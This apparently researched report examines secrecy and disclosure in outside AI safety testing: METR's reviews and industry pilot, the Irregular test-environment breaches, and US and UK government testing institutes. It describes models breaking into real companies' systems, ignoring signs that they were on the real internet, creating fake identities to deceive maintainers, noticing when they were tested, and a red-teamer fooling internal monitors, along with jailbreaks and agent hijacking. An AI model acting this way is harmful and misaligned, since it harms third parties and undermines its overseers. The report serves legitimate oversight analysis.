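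Because Anthropic and METR exchanged drafts, the final versions showed fewer of the problems that the review had found. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published one listed 9 and 3, largely because Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. METR mentioned the earlier count only in a footnote. A reader who saw only the final versions would overestimate how good Anthropic's reasoning had been before outsiders checked it.

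In 2026, METR published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR one version dated 11 February and a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) recommended that readers use its review of the original. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak. It suspected that the model could sometimes detect when it was being tested, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed.

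The harshest review came in May and concerned the risk that a model might automate research and development. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's February 2026 risk report adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised its sample size and question wording. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. Confidentiality did not stop METR from criticising a company that had shown it private material, although a company that volunteers for several reviews is probably more tolerant of criticism than most.

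That report also showed how a company can withhold information without redacting anything. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic did not ask for comment on any specific redactions, yet the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including the survey and internal research tests. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published that evidence. A redaction shows readers where something is missing and gives a reviewer a specific passage to judge, but when a company leaves evidence out from the start, the reviewer has to ask the broader question of what the report should have contained.

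### The four-company pilot of 2026

METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers the autumn of that year, sets out a plan to assess each developer as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. Until then, METR had mostly examined one model or one company's report at a time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot of the new approach, and METR published the results in May 2026 as its first *Frontier Risk Report*.

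The plan required new contracts. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on them, METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report, more than 300 pages long, on all four. Each company could approve which of its non-public evidence METR released, but none had editorial control over the public report, according to METR's announcement, as reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

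This is a large change from 2023, when METR had to ask permission to publish anything. A company that must approve a whole document can object to a conclusion while claiming to protect a secret. Under the pilot's terms, a company could decide whether a fact about its training methods became public but had no right to tone down METR's judgement of the danger.

The companies gave METR considerable access and information in exchange for that more limited control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR tested the most capable internal models at all four companies, received non-public information about how the companies used them, and learned of incidents that the companies had not made public. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for three weeks, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for serious misbehaviour. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes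 his task as imagining that he was an evil Claude. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but METR judged that they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been reading his notes and brainstorming. METR published a separate account of this exercise in March and reported on a similar one at OpenAI in October.

METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think they could hide a large one from an active investigation. METR credited its access for letting it make this judgement firmly, without the caveats in its previous assessments. The terms also let it warn the public about models that the public could not yet use.

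Even when companies do not control a report's conclusions, their right to withhold facts can weaken it. If METR's main evidence for an alarming finding is an internal incident that the company refuses to release, METR could publish the finding without its best support, which would make it easy to dismiss, or replace it with a vaguer one that the public evidence supports. The companies also decided which private incidents to tell METR about, and then had a say over which of those details reached the public. The resulting collection can show that certain kinds of misbehaviour occur, but not how often they occur or which company has the most.

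Readers also learn less about each company from METR's summary than the company learns from the private reports. The summary describes the monitoring systems as of "variable quality" but doesn't name the companies with the weaker ones. The private reports give each company a reason to fix its own faults, but a customer or regulator would need more than the summary to compare the four.

### What a silent exit would hide

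Control over particular facts matters less if a developer has the right to a silent exit, which means it can leave an assessment without the public learning that it took part. The example below is hypothetical and does not describe the terms of METR's pilot.

Suppose that evaluators start 100 assessments and find something serious in 20 of them. Companies withdraw from 10 of those 20 because they expect a bad report. They also withdraw from 4 of the other 80 for ordinary reasons, such as a reorganisation or a staff shortage.

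| | Company stays | Company leaves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious finding | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| No serious finding | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

Before anyone leaves, an outsider should put the chance of a serious finding at 20%. If a company then leaves publicly, the outsider can look at the 14 exits, 10 of which followed a serious finding:

P(serious finding | exit) = (0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 71%

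When an evaluator publicly quits an assessment, the exit is a strong warning even if the evaluator never reveals any results. If the exit is kept secret, the public loses that warning and also misjudges how often assessments find serious problems. It sees 86 completed assessments, 10 of them with serious findings, and concludes that the rate is about 12% when the true figure is 20%.

Knowing that silent exits were possible would not help outsiders much. They would see only that a company was missing from the published results, and most missing companies may never have joined. Suppose 100 companies never joined and 20 of them have a serious problem, the same rate as among the others. Adding the 14 that left, 10 of which have a serious problem, makes 30 out of 114 missing companies. That is about 26%, only slightly above the 20% that outsiders started with.

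How strongly a visible exit suggests a serious finding depends on the assumed rates. If companies withdrew from 20% of the assessments that found nothing serious, an exit would raise the chance of a serious finding only to about 38%, and readers would be wrong to treat it as an admission. A company that withdrew for an ordinary reason would then suffer unfairly, which is one argument for letting it withdraw without public notice.

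A better argument for silence is that some companies might refuse to start an assessment they could not leave discreetly. If half of them refused, the evaluators would begin only 50 assessments and find 10 serious problems. The public would get 5 reports of serious findings and see 7 companies leave, 5 of them with something serious to conceal. Under the silent arrangement, the public would get 10 such reports and no visible exits. It would then be hard to say which arrangement informs the public better, and the silent one would let evaluators privately warn twice as many companies. The case for silence therefore depends heavily on how many companies would stay away. It is most convincing for a first trial and much less so once taking part has become normal, because refusing to join would then attract attention.

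### Money, free tokens and partnership labels

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments. On its About page, METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with a small part from a contract to advise the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. With this much independent funding, METR can publish a review that a developer dislikes without putting its payroll at risk.

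It does accept free tokens, the units of text by which developers meter use of their models. METR calls the amount "significant" and uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering. *Featured Research* names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the suppliers. Tokens for testing a company's own model are hard to object to, since charging the tester would only reduce testing. Tokens for METR's general research and engineering are closer to a donation. METR gives no figure for the tokens' value on its About page, so readers can't compare them with the $71 million or judge how much METR relies on them. METR's dependence on developers for access is more serious, since no donor can supply access if a developer refuses.

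METR now links from its home page to the principles that govern its work with AI companies, and from its About page to a full conflict-of-interest policy. In its summary of that policy, METR says its highest priority is to assess companies accurately and impartially, and it commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in the relevant report. Disclosure in the report is the most useful of these commitments because few people who read a particular finding see a general statement on a website, as METR discovered in 2024. METR staff have also contributed to AEF-1, a proposed standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators.

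One result of this openness is that METR labels each assessment in *Featured Research* either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Of the 22 assessments listed from March 2023 to September 2026, 19 are partnerships, done with some cooperation from the company concerned. The other three cover models that anyone can download and test without asking, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Readers could not look this up so quickly in 2024, when people were arguing over METR's access.

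The label is imprecise, though. It covers both the 2023 tests, in which METR had no right to publish and never saw the final GPT-4, and the 2026 pilot, in which METR had access to internal models and controlled its own conclusions. It also doesn't distinguish a company that could review the text from one that only supplied tokens. Briefly stating the type of access and any right of approval beside each title would give readers much more information without exposing anything confidential.

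A label also needs a published assessment. METR names Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but none of the 22 titles on METR's list mentions Amazon. There may be a simple explanation, such as that Amazon published the results itself, as OpenAI did in GPT-4's system card, but a reader can't tell from the list.

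## Irregular: one testing firm, four clients and separate disclosures

Unlike METR, Irregular charges AI developers for its work. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the company in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. It builds simulated computer networks in which developers can measure how well an unreleased model carries out cyberattacks. In September 2025 it announced that it had raised $80 million, at a valuation CNBC put at $450 million, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Its clients include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and it was open about most of them. In Ynet's *Meet the gatekeepers of AI*, a profile published before the events described here, the founders explained how they had won the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as clients.

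Some of Irregular's test environments were supposed to be closed off from the internet but had a live connection. In the first half of 2026, models from all four developers used that connection to enter real companies' systems. Irregular told the developers in late July. The public learned about three developers' cases by 5 August, but about Google's only on 18 September.

### How the developers found out

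The earliest known incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Others followed in April and May. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection at the time, and the two affected organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either.

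On 21 July OpenAI disclosed a separate incident, in which its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records for similar incidents on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, had found three incidents by the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had done something similar, and it told Google at about the same time.

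A client found the fault, and within days Irregular warned that client's competitors. The contracts, whatever their terms, did not prevent this. OpenAI wrote that Irregular had also told it of related incidents at other labs, but did not make clear whether Irregular had named those labs.

### What the public could know at each date

When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it named Irregular and urged other developers to search their own records. Readers who knew Irregular's client list could suspect that OpenAI and Google had a similar problem but could not find out, although Irregular had told OpenAI on 29 July.

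On 4 August, OpenAI announced its own case, in which one of its models had broken into a real website during an Irregular test. The remark about "other labs", in the plural, suggested that the fault had affected at least one more developer.

That developer appeared to be Meta. On 5 August The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside service, and Meta confirmed it the same day. Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta had learned of the incident from Irregular and planned to publish a full retrospective once it had all the facts. They also reported that OpenAI's breach had occurred in the same evaluation as Anthropic's, citing a person who was unnamed because the information was not public. Irregular's spokesperson confirmed that Meta's case involved the same fault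 as Anthropic's.

On 7 August Martin (2026) reported, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that Irregular would not say whether these three were the only affected clients. A spokesperson said that the company's investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details". The spokesperson added that there were "no current open issues", but would not say whether "issues" meant faulty test environments or undisclosed incidents.

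A week or so later Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, and readers had reason to think the list of clients was complete. In the opening summary, Irregular says it timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had made no public comment. Further down, Irregular says the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. Only someone who compared the two passages would have suspected that a client was missing. A news report in August criticised the post for not stating whether affected third parties had been notified, and the post now states that they have been, so Irregular may have edited it since. If the phrase about all relevant customers was there from the start, it was more misleading than the refusal to answer on 7 August.

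In September Anthropic disclosed the January incident, which its first search had missed. To disclose quickly, Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search its records, and they overlooked some runs that had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while collecting material for METR. Its summary attributes all four incidents to "the same evaluation partner" without repeating Irregular's name, though readers could identify the firm from the July post.

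Google commented publicly on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular confirmed that all four developers' breaches were part of one issue and that it had told the developers in late July.

| Developer | When it knew | When the public knew | How the case became public | Organisations its models entered |
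|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July | Its own announcement | Three, plus those in the January incident |
| OpenAI | 29 July | 4 August | Its own announcement | One |
| Meta | Late July | 5 August | A news report, then confirmation | One |
| Google | Late July | 18 September | A news report, then confirmation | Three |

Anthropic and OpenAI each took six days to disclose their cases publicly. Google took about seven weeks, and there is no evidence that it would have disclosed its case when it did without the newspaper's report. Meta might have announced its case anyway, since it had known of it for only about a week.

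Google disclosed the least during those seven weeks, so anyone comparing the developers would have concluded that its models had stayed within bounds in tests where its competitors' models had not. Meanwhile, Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosures prompted Senator Bernie Sanders to demand that the two companies pause development.

### One issue or several incidents

Irregular described the cases as "not materially separate incidents" because they shared a cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, and the difference matters most to the organisations whose systems the models entered, because each had its own breach to investigate.

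Irregular's account of the cause also conflicts with Anthropic's. Irregular wrote that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic reported that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Lahav later told Globes that one configuration error had affected an environment used for many different tests (*Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*). His version fits both companies' facts better because it attributes several incidents to one fault.

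Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, explains that the distinction matters because four developers independently losing control of four models would naturally suggest that the models have become too capable to contain, while one supplier leaving a connection open looks more like poor supplier management. She suggests that the public was given the first explanation when the second was true.

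This is partly fair. All three developers that spoke by 5 August had named Irregular, so the common supplier was not hidden for long. The second story can also be too comforting, because the open connection gave the models an opportunity but does not fully explain what they did. Irregular wrote that the main incident showed nothing particularly notable about any specific model's behaviour. Anthropic had taken a similar view in July, when it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (of the model's aims and conduct). After a longer investigation, it withdrew much of that and called the incidents serious. It found that its models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they had been reckless in pursuing their task.

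Nobody outside Irregular can say how many organisations the models entered. The developers' accounts add up to eight, excluding Anthropic's January incident, but they may count one company more than once. In one scenario, the name of an invented target happened to match a real company's web address, and models from several developers attacked that company. If all four developers' accounts include it and no other organisation appears twice, the total is five. Each developer knows about its own cases. Irregular is in a position to compare them all but has not published a total.

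Irregular did publish a rate of fewer than one incident per 10,000 advanced simulations. Without the number of simulations, readers can't work out how many incidents there were. The total would be fewer than 10 in 100,000 simulations, or fewer than 100 in a million. Woodward complained that nothing in the post was "falsifiable by an outside reader".

### The mistaken link to Hugging Face

Some press reports connected Irregular with the attack on Hugging Face as well. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, a Guardian article in The Irish Times, lists that attack among the cases involving Irregular. It also reports that Irregular informed Google after discovering the attack.

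The developers' own reports contradict the link between Irregular and the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI stated on 4 August that the two incidents were separate. According to Anthropic, the Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation on CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI's models had to exploit an unknown flaw to get out. In the Irregular cases the connection was already open. Lahav denies any involvement, and Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* calls the Hugging Face breach a different matter. Lahav has an obvious interest in the denial, but OpenAI's account is believable because OpenAI would have gained from blaming a supplier for such an embarrassing incident and did not do so.

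OpenAI's two incidents are easy to confuse because they happened within a few weeks of each other, both ended in a breach of somebody else's systems, and Irregular had published no list of its cases. But confusing them makes an attack in which models broke out of a closed environment look like another case in which the environment had been left open.

### Whether a contract required the silence

None of the companies cited an NDA or any other contract term as the reason for its silence, and no journalist who covered the story reported one. Irregular cited its unfinished investigation on 7 August and, in its later post, respect for its clients' "respective processes". The cause of the silence is unknown. The case shows what happens when a supplier leaves disclosure to its clients, but it does not prove that a contract clause forced Irregular to do so.

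The unfinished investigation can justify refusing to give a final number, but it is a poor explanation by itself. Irregular had told Google about its breaches the week before, so it already knew that the three public cases were not the only ones.

Client confidentiality fits the facts better. Irregular confirmed its part in each developer's case only after that developer had gone public or a journalist had forced disclosure. OpenAI's published contract excerpts treat a supplier's work product as confidential, and if Irregular signed similar terms, it would have needed permission to announce its test findings. But Irregular's contracts are not public, and it might have behaved the same way without such a clause. It had four valuable clients to keep and its own reputation to protect, and it faced possible legal trouble because the models had entered computer systems without the owners' consent.

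A truthful answer on 7 August would also have come close to naming Google, because Irregular's founders had publicly identified OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as clients, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed incidents. If Irregular had admitted that another client was affected, journalists would have called Google first. METR's staff face the same difficulty when someone asks which unreleased models they have seen.

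### Google's reason and the case against it

Google told the Guardian that it had not thought public disclosure necessary because its model had not damaged the three companies, and that it had made sure they all knew. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said that "in all three of these instances, the model stopped". Google also said that it had notified authorities, but did not specify which.

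There is a reasonable case for this. The three companies needed the information most, and they got it. Irregular had closed the connection by then, so a public warning would not have protected anyone from that fault. Other developers and testing firms with similar arrangements needed a warning, but Anthropic had already given them one.

Even so, the public would want to know more than whether the three companies were harmed. In August, before Google's case came out, security professionals complained that disclosures about that summer's incidents fell short of normal practice elsewhere in the technology industry. The Record drew a comparison with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose own tests had also led models to act against real targets. Like Google, the institute found that no harm had resulted, but it published a technical report anyway. It named the models, gave the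 number, nature and detection times of the incidents, and committed to an independent review.

Google's assurance that the model stopped also needs checking, as Anthropic's experience shows. An internal Anthropic research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and in July the company presented this as a hopeful sign. Anthropic later reran the model from various points in the same test, and in most reruns it carried on attacking, so the first result may have been luck. Google has described three cases in which Gemini stopped, but has not indicated how often it would stop in the same situation. Anthropic corrected its first account publicly because it had published one. If it had published nothing, its overly favourable early reading might have remained its private conclusion.

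### A supplier that knows about everyone's incidents

The arrangement put Irregular in a better position than anyone else to see the whole problem, but also gave it strong reasons not to describe it. Each developer could decide when to announce its own case, but none could give a full account of the fault because each had seen only its own model's runs. If Irregular had issued a statement covering all four cases, it would have taken the decision about timing away from its clients. Irregular waited, so the timing for everyone depended on the slowest client.

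Secrecy may also have contributed slightly to one of the incidents. Nevo told Globes that a case at Anthropic arose partly from instructions that Anthropic gave its model and that Irregular could not see. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but the environment it was using did. Each company knew only half of what it needed to notice the contradiction. Nevo did not say why Irregular could not see the instructions, and perhaps nobody had thought to share them. His account also shifts some of the blame to a client, but Anthropic too described a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular has since promised a clearer process for agreeing with its clients on the setup and assumptions of each test.

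The other changes announced so far also improve communication between the companies more than communication with the public. Irregular wants a framework, agreed in advance, for sharing evidence such as records of what a model did. OpenAI is reviewing how it and its testers notify each other of incidents. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. None of the three has announced a rule on who informs the public, or how soon, when a fault affects several clients of one supplier.

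Irregular also promised a white paper on running such tests safely. Later in the autumn, Lahav blamed human error and time pressure in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said his company had fixed the problem "during the same day where everything happened". The incidents were spread over several months, so he must have meant the day Irregular learned of them. Bloomberg noted that he had still disclosed few technical details.

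The affair does not seem to have hurt the business. Nevo said Irregular had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had become closer. In late September, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* reported that the company was seeking new investment at more than three times its value a year earlier. Some of that increase must reflect growing demand for security testing. The developers may also have judged that a supplier which had just repaired a serious fault was safer than an untried one, and they would have noticed that it had not spoken publicly about any of them without permission.

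The most thorough outside inquiry covers only one of the four clients. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR at least eight weeks to investigate its incidents, with access to records from outside the period when they occurred. METR may also question Anthropic's employees, and the company will let them share confidential information. The inquiry could settle much of what remains unclear about Claude's behaviour and the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. But Anthropic cannot give METR access to what Irregular recorded for Google, OpenAI or Meta, so the inquiry is unlikely to produce the total that Irregular has not published.

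## Government testing institutes: partners named, terms unpublished

Unlike Irregular, which answers to the developers that pay it, government testing bodies answer to the public. The two best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. Both test models before release and have usually announced which developers they work with, but their announcements include much less about the terms. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its results.

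### The American agreements

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It would also do joint research with the companies and suggest safety improvements to them.

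The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. If so, either company could have stopped supplying models without penalty. NIST did not say whether anyone would tell the public if that happened, or who would decide what the testers could publish.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently hand over models with reduced safeguards or none, evaluators from other parts of government may join in, and testing can take place in classified settings. But the announcement, like the one in 2024, doesn't include the text of the agreements or explain who may publish the findings or how a company may withdraw.

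NIST also disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships, presumably including the 2024 memoranda, to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Outsiders had never seen the original terms, and the disclosure did not reveal whether the new ones gave the companies more or less control over the results.

Soon after the May announcement, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the new agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order on AI. The partners' names were already public, and NIST had emailed the announcement to subscribers, so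 removing the page made the relationships harder to look up but not secret.

### What AISI and the companies disclosed in 2025

The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (September 2025) states that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the institute extensive access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. It refers readers to the companies' own websites for the findings.

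Tom Whittaker, of the law firm Burges Salmon, summarised the companies' disclosures in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. He wrote that AISI and CAISI attacked several versions of the filters protecting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They got past the filters with disguised text, among other methods, and found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic redesigned the filters as a result.

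CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for users. Under some conditions, CAISI could combine them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI separately tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. For this work, OpenAI gave AISI versions of the models without safeguards and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger.

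This disclosure is fairly generous. Readers learned which models the institutes had tested, what kind of access they had and roughly what they found. But they learned the findings from the companies whose products had the flaws, and in Whittaker's summary every group of findings led to a fix or an improvement. A company writing about its own product has a reason to choose such examples. It also has a good reason not to describe a weakness it hasn't yet fixed, so an outsider can't tell whether an omission protects the public or the company.

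AISI has shown that it can publish bad news itself. Its August 2026 report described models that acted against real targets during its own tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The models created fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and tried to deceive people who maintain real software. AISI had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the report embarrassed the institute as well as two of its partners.

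Either AISI has a right to publish such findings or the companies chose not to object, and the difference would matter if one did. METR told readers of its 2026 report that no company had editorial control over it, but AISI's 2025 post contains no such assurance.

### Working out who tested a model

An agreement between an institute and a developer doesn't show whether the institute tested a particular model. NIST said in its May 2026 announcement that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The announcement didn't list any of the evaluations, even those of models already on sale.

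Outsiders can look for clues in the safety documents that developers publish with their models. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. A reader might conclude that CAISI had not tested the models, or had tested them and found nothing.

Two sources told Transformer that CAISI was still testing frontier models as before, and it seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the US government used export controls to force the model offline. The findings might be missing from Anthropic's document because CAISI started testing too late, or because it reported them only within the government. Transformer believes the evaluations had little influence on the decision to block the model. Without seeing the evaluations, outsiders cannot judge whether officials ignored a reassuring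 result or acted on an alarming one.

### How CAISI stopped publishing

Until June 2026, CAISI published reports on what AI models could do and how they compared. That month, according to Hindustan Times, administration officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to halt the reports while the government carried out the president's new executive order. CAISI continued to test models for other parts of the government.

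Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and they had not resumed by 8 November, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By then the government had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent director, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

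There is no sign that developers demanded this silence. OpenAI had urged officials to preserve CAISI's powers and later asked for more money for it. Companies have a commercial reason to favour a respected civilian tester, since its approval reassures customers. OpenAI may also have preferred CAISI to the security officials who were likely to replace it. The case shows that a government institute's superiors can stop it from publishing even if its contracts allow it to publish everything.

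### The framework shown only to large developers

The executive order of June 2026 required officials to write a framework for reviewing advanced models before release, and they finished it by the 1 August deadline. On the morning of 4 August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Later that day officials briefed a small group of companies and told them the text would stay private. They also announced plans for a public event to promote it, as Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons.

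Public knowledge of the contents comes mostly from people who spoke to journalists. Nolan reports that the framework covers state-of-the-art closed models (ones their developers don't release for download) that pose a risk to national security. A developer may submit such a model up to 30 days before launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees may have only limited access to it. Certain "trusted partners" get early access to the most powerful models. The June order lets the government classify the tests that determine which models qualify, and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

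Smaller companies had several complaints. Those that officials had not briefed knew so little about the process that they could hardly decide whether to volunteer. Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did not know whether they could submit them. Some feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) sums up the complaint in its title.

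Nolan also reports the opposing argument that companies outside the framework could catch up with the leaders because they avoid a review of up to 30 days. Which effect is larger depends on how much customers care about the review. The large companies' advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because one person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", although companies that attended can at least ask officials what they mean.

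### The freedom-of-information case

Protect Democracy, an American non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued four agencies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the non-profit's argument that the executive branch was deciding which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without legislation authorising it and without disclosing which companies were involved.

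The government soon released 132 pages, with nearly everything blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little more from them than that two senior science and technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which companies joined a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE.

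On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite reaching an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It had to supply an index that describes each record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny, a small news site, summarises the index in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

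| Records withheld | Pages | Date | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework | 7 | 31 July 2026 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, and privileged government communications |
| A draft executive order, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before release | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential commercial information |

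By 25 June, five weeks before it finished the framework, the government was already telling companies which customers could have early access. The legal basis for this is no clearer than before, because a draft order may contain lawyers' reasoning but has no legal force of its own. The index also lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, perhaps because nobody wrote any down or perhaps because the agencies didn't find them. Outsiders still can't learn what a company promises when it joins or how it can leave.

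According to the index, the trusted partners in the third row come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted to the government for national security purposes. The government now cites the developers' commercial interests as one reason to withhold its own decisions about who gets access.

The national security claim also appears to conflict with an earlier White House statement. In its letter, the government warns that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", and that no part of any record can safely be separated and released. But when the lawsuit began, a White House spokesperson defended the secrecy by saying that even if things are unclassified, "that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This implies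 that at least some of the material was unclassified, though officials may have classified it later, or the spokesperson may have meant other documents. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds in the documents it reviewed.

### What security can justify

Some of what government testers know would be dangerous to publish. Their tests for cyberattacks or biological weapons may draw on secret intelligence, and an enemy could infer from a full list of the tests what they don't cover. The names of the trusted partners are sensitive too, because a foreign intelligence service seeking early access to a powerful hacking model could try to break into the least careful partner.

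These reasons apply only to particular facts. *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, accepts that the government should hide details that could help someone carry out an attack, but argues that it has no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. This seems right. It is hard to see how an enemy could use the definition of "state of the art", and a developer needs it to know whether the framework applies to its model.

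A government might also fear that developers would adjust their models to fall just below a published threshold. That fear is a sensible reason to keep test questions from developers, as Epoch AI tried to do with part of FrontierMath. But it can't explain why a government would brief only the largest developers, because they have the most to gain from exploiting the rules.

Public bodies also have a stronger duty than private testers to explain themselves. A company can ignore a METR report it dislikes and launch anyway, but the US government may impose export controls on the model of a company that displeases it, as it did with Anthropic. If officials publish neither the rules nor the results, nobody can tell whether they blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company that made it. Secrecy hurts honest officials too, because they cannot show that they treated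 every company alike.

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a US agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. The comparison has limits, because a detailed report on a jailbreak could help someone misuse a model, whereas crash data doesn't help anyone cause a crash. But the car agency also publishes the standards that every manufacturer has to meet, which carry no such risk.

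The secrecy may also affect Britain's institute, AISI, which depends on American companies for early access to the most capable models. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that it was still unclear whether the framework prevented developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. If it restricts AISI's access, an unpublished rule could deprive the British public of its main official source of findings about those models.

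## Why safety organisations find it hard to refuse

Private testers such as METR and Apollo Research cannot force a developer to give them access to an unreleased model. An organisation that objects to the developer's secrecy terms may therefore have to accept them or go without access.

### The developer's advantage

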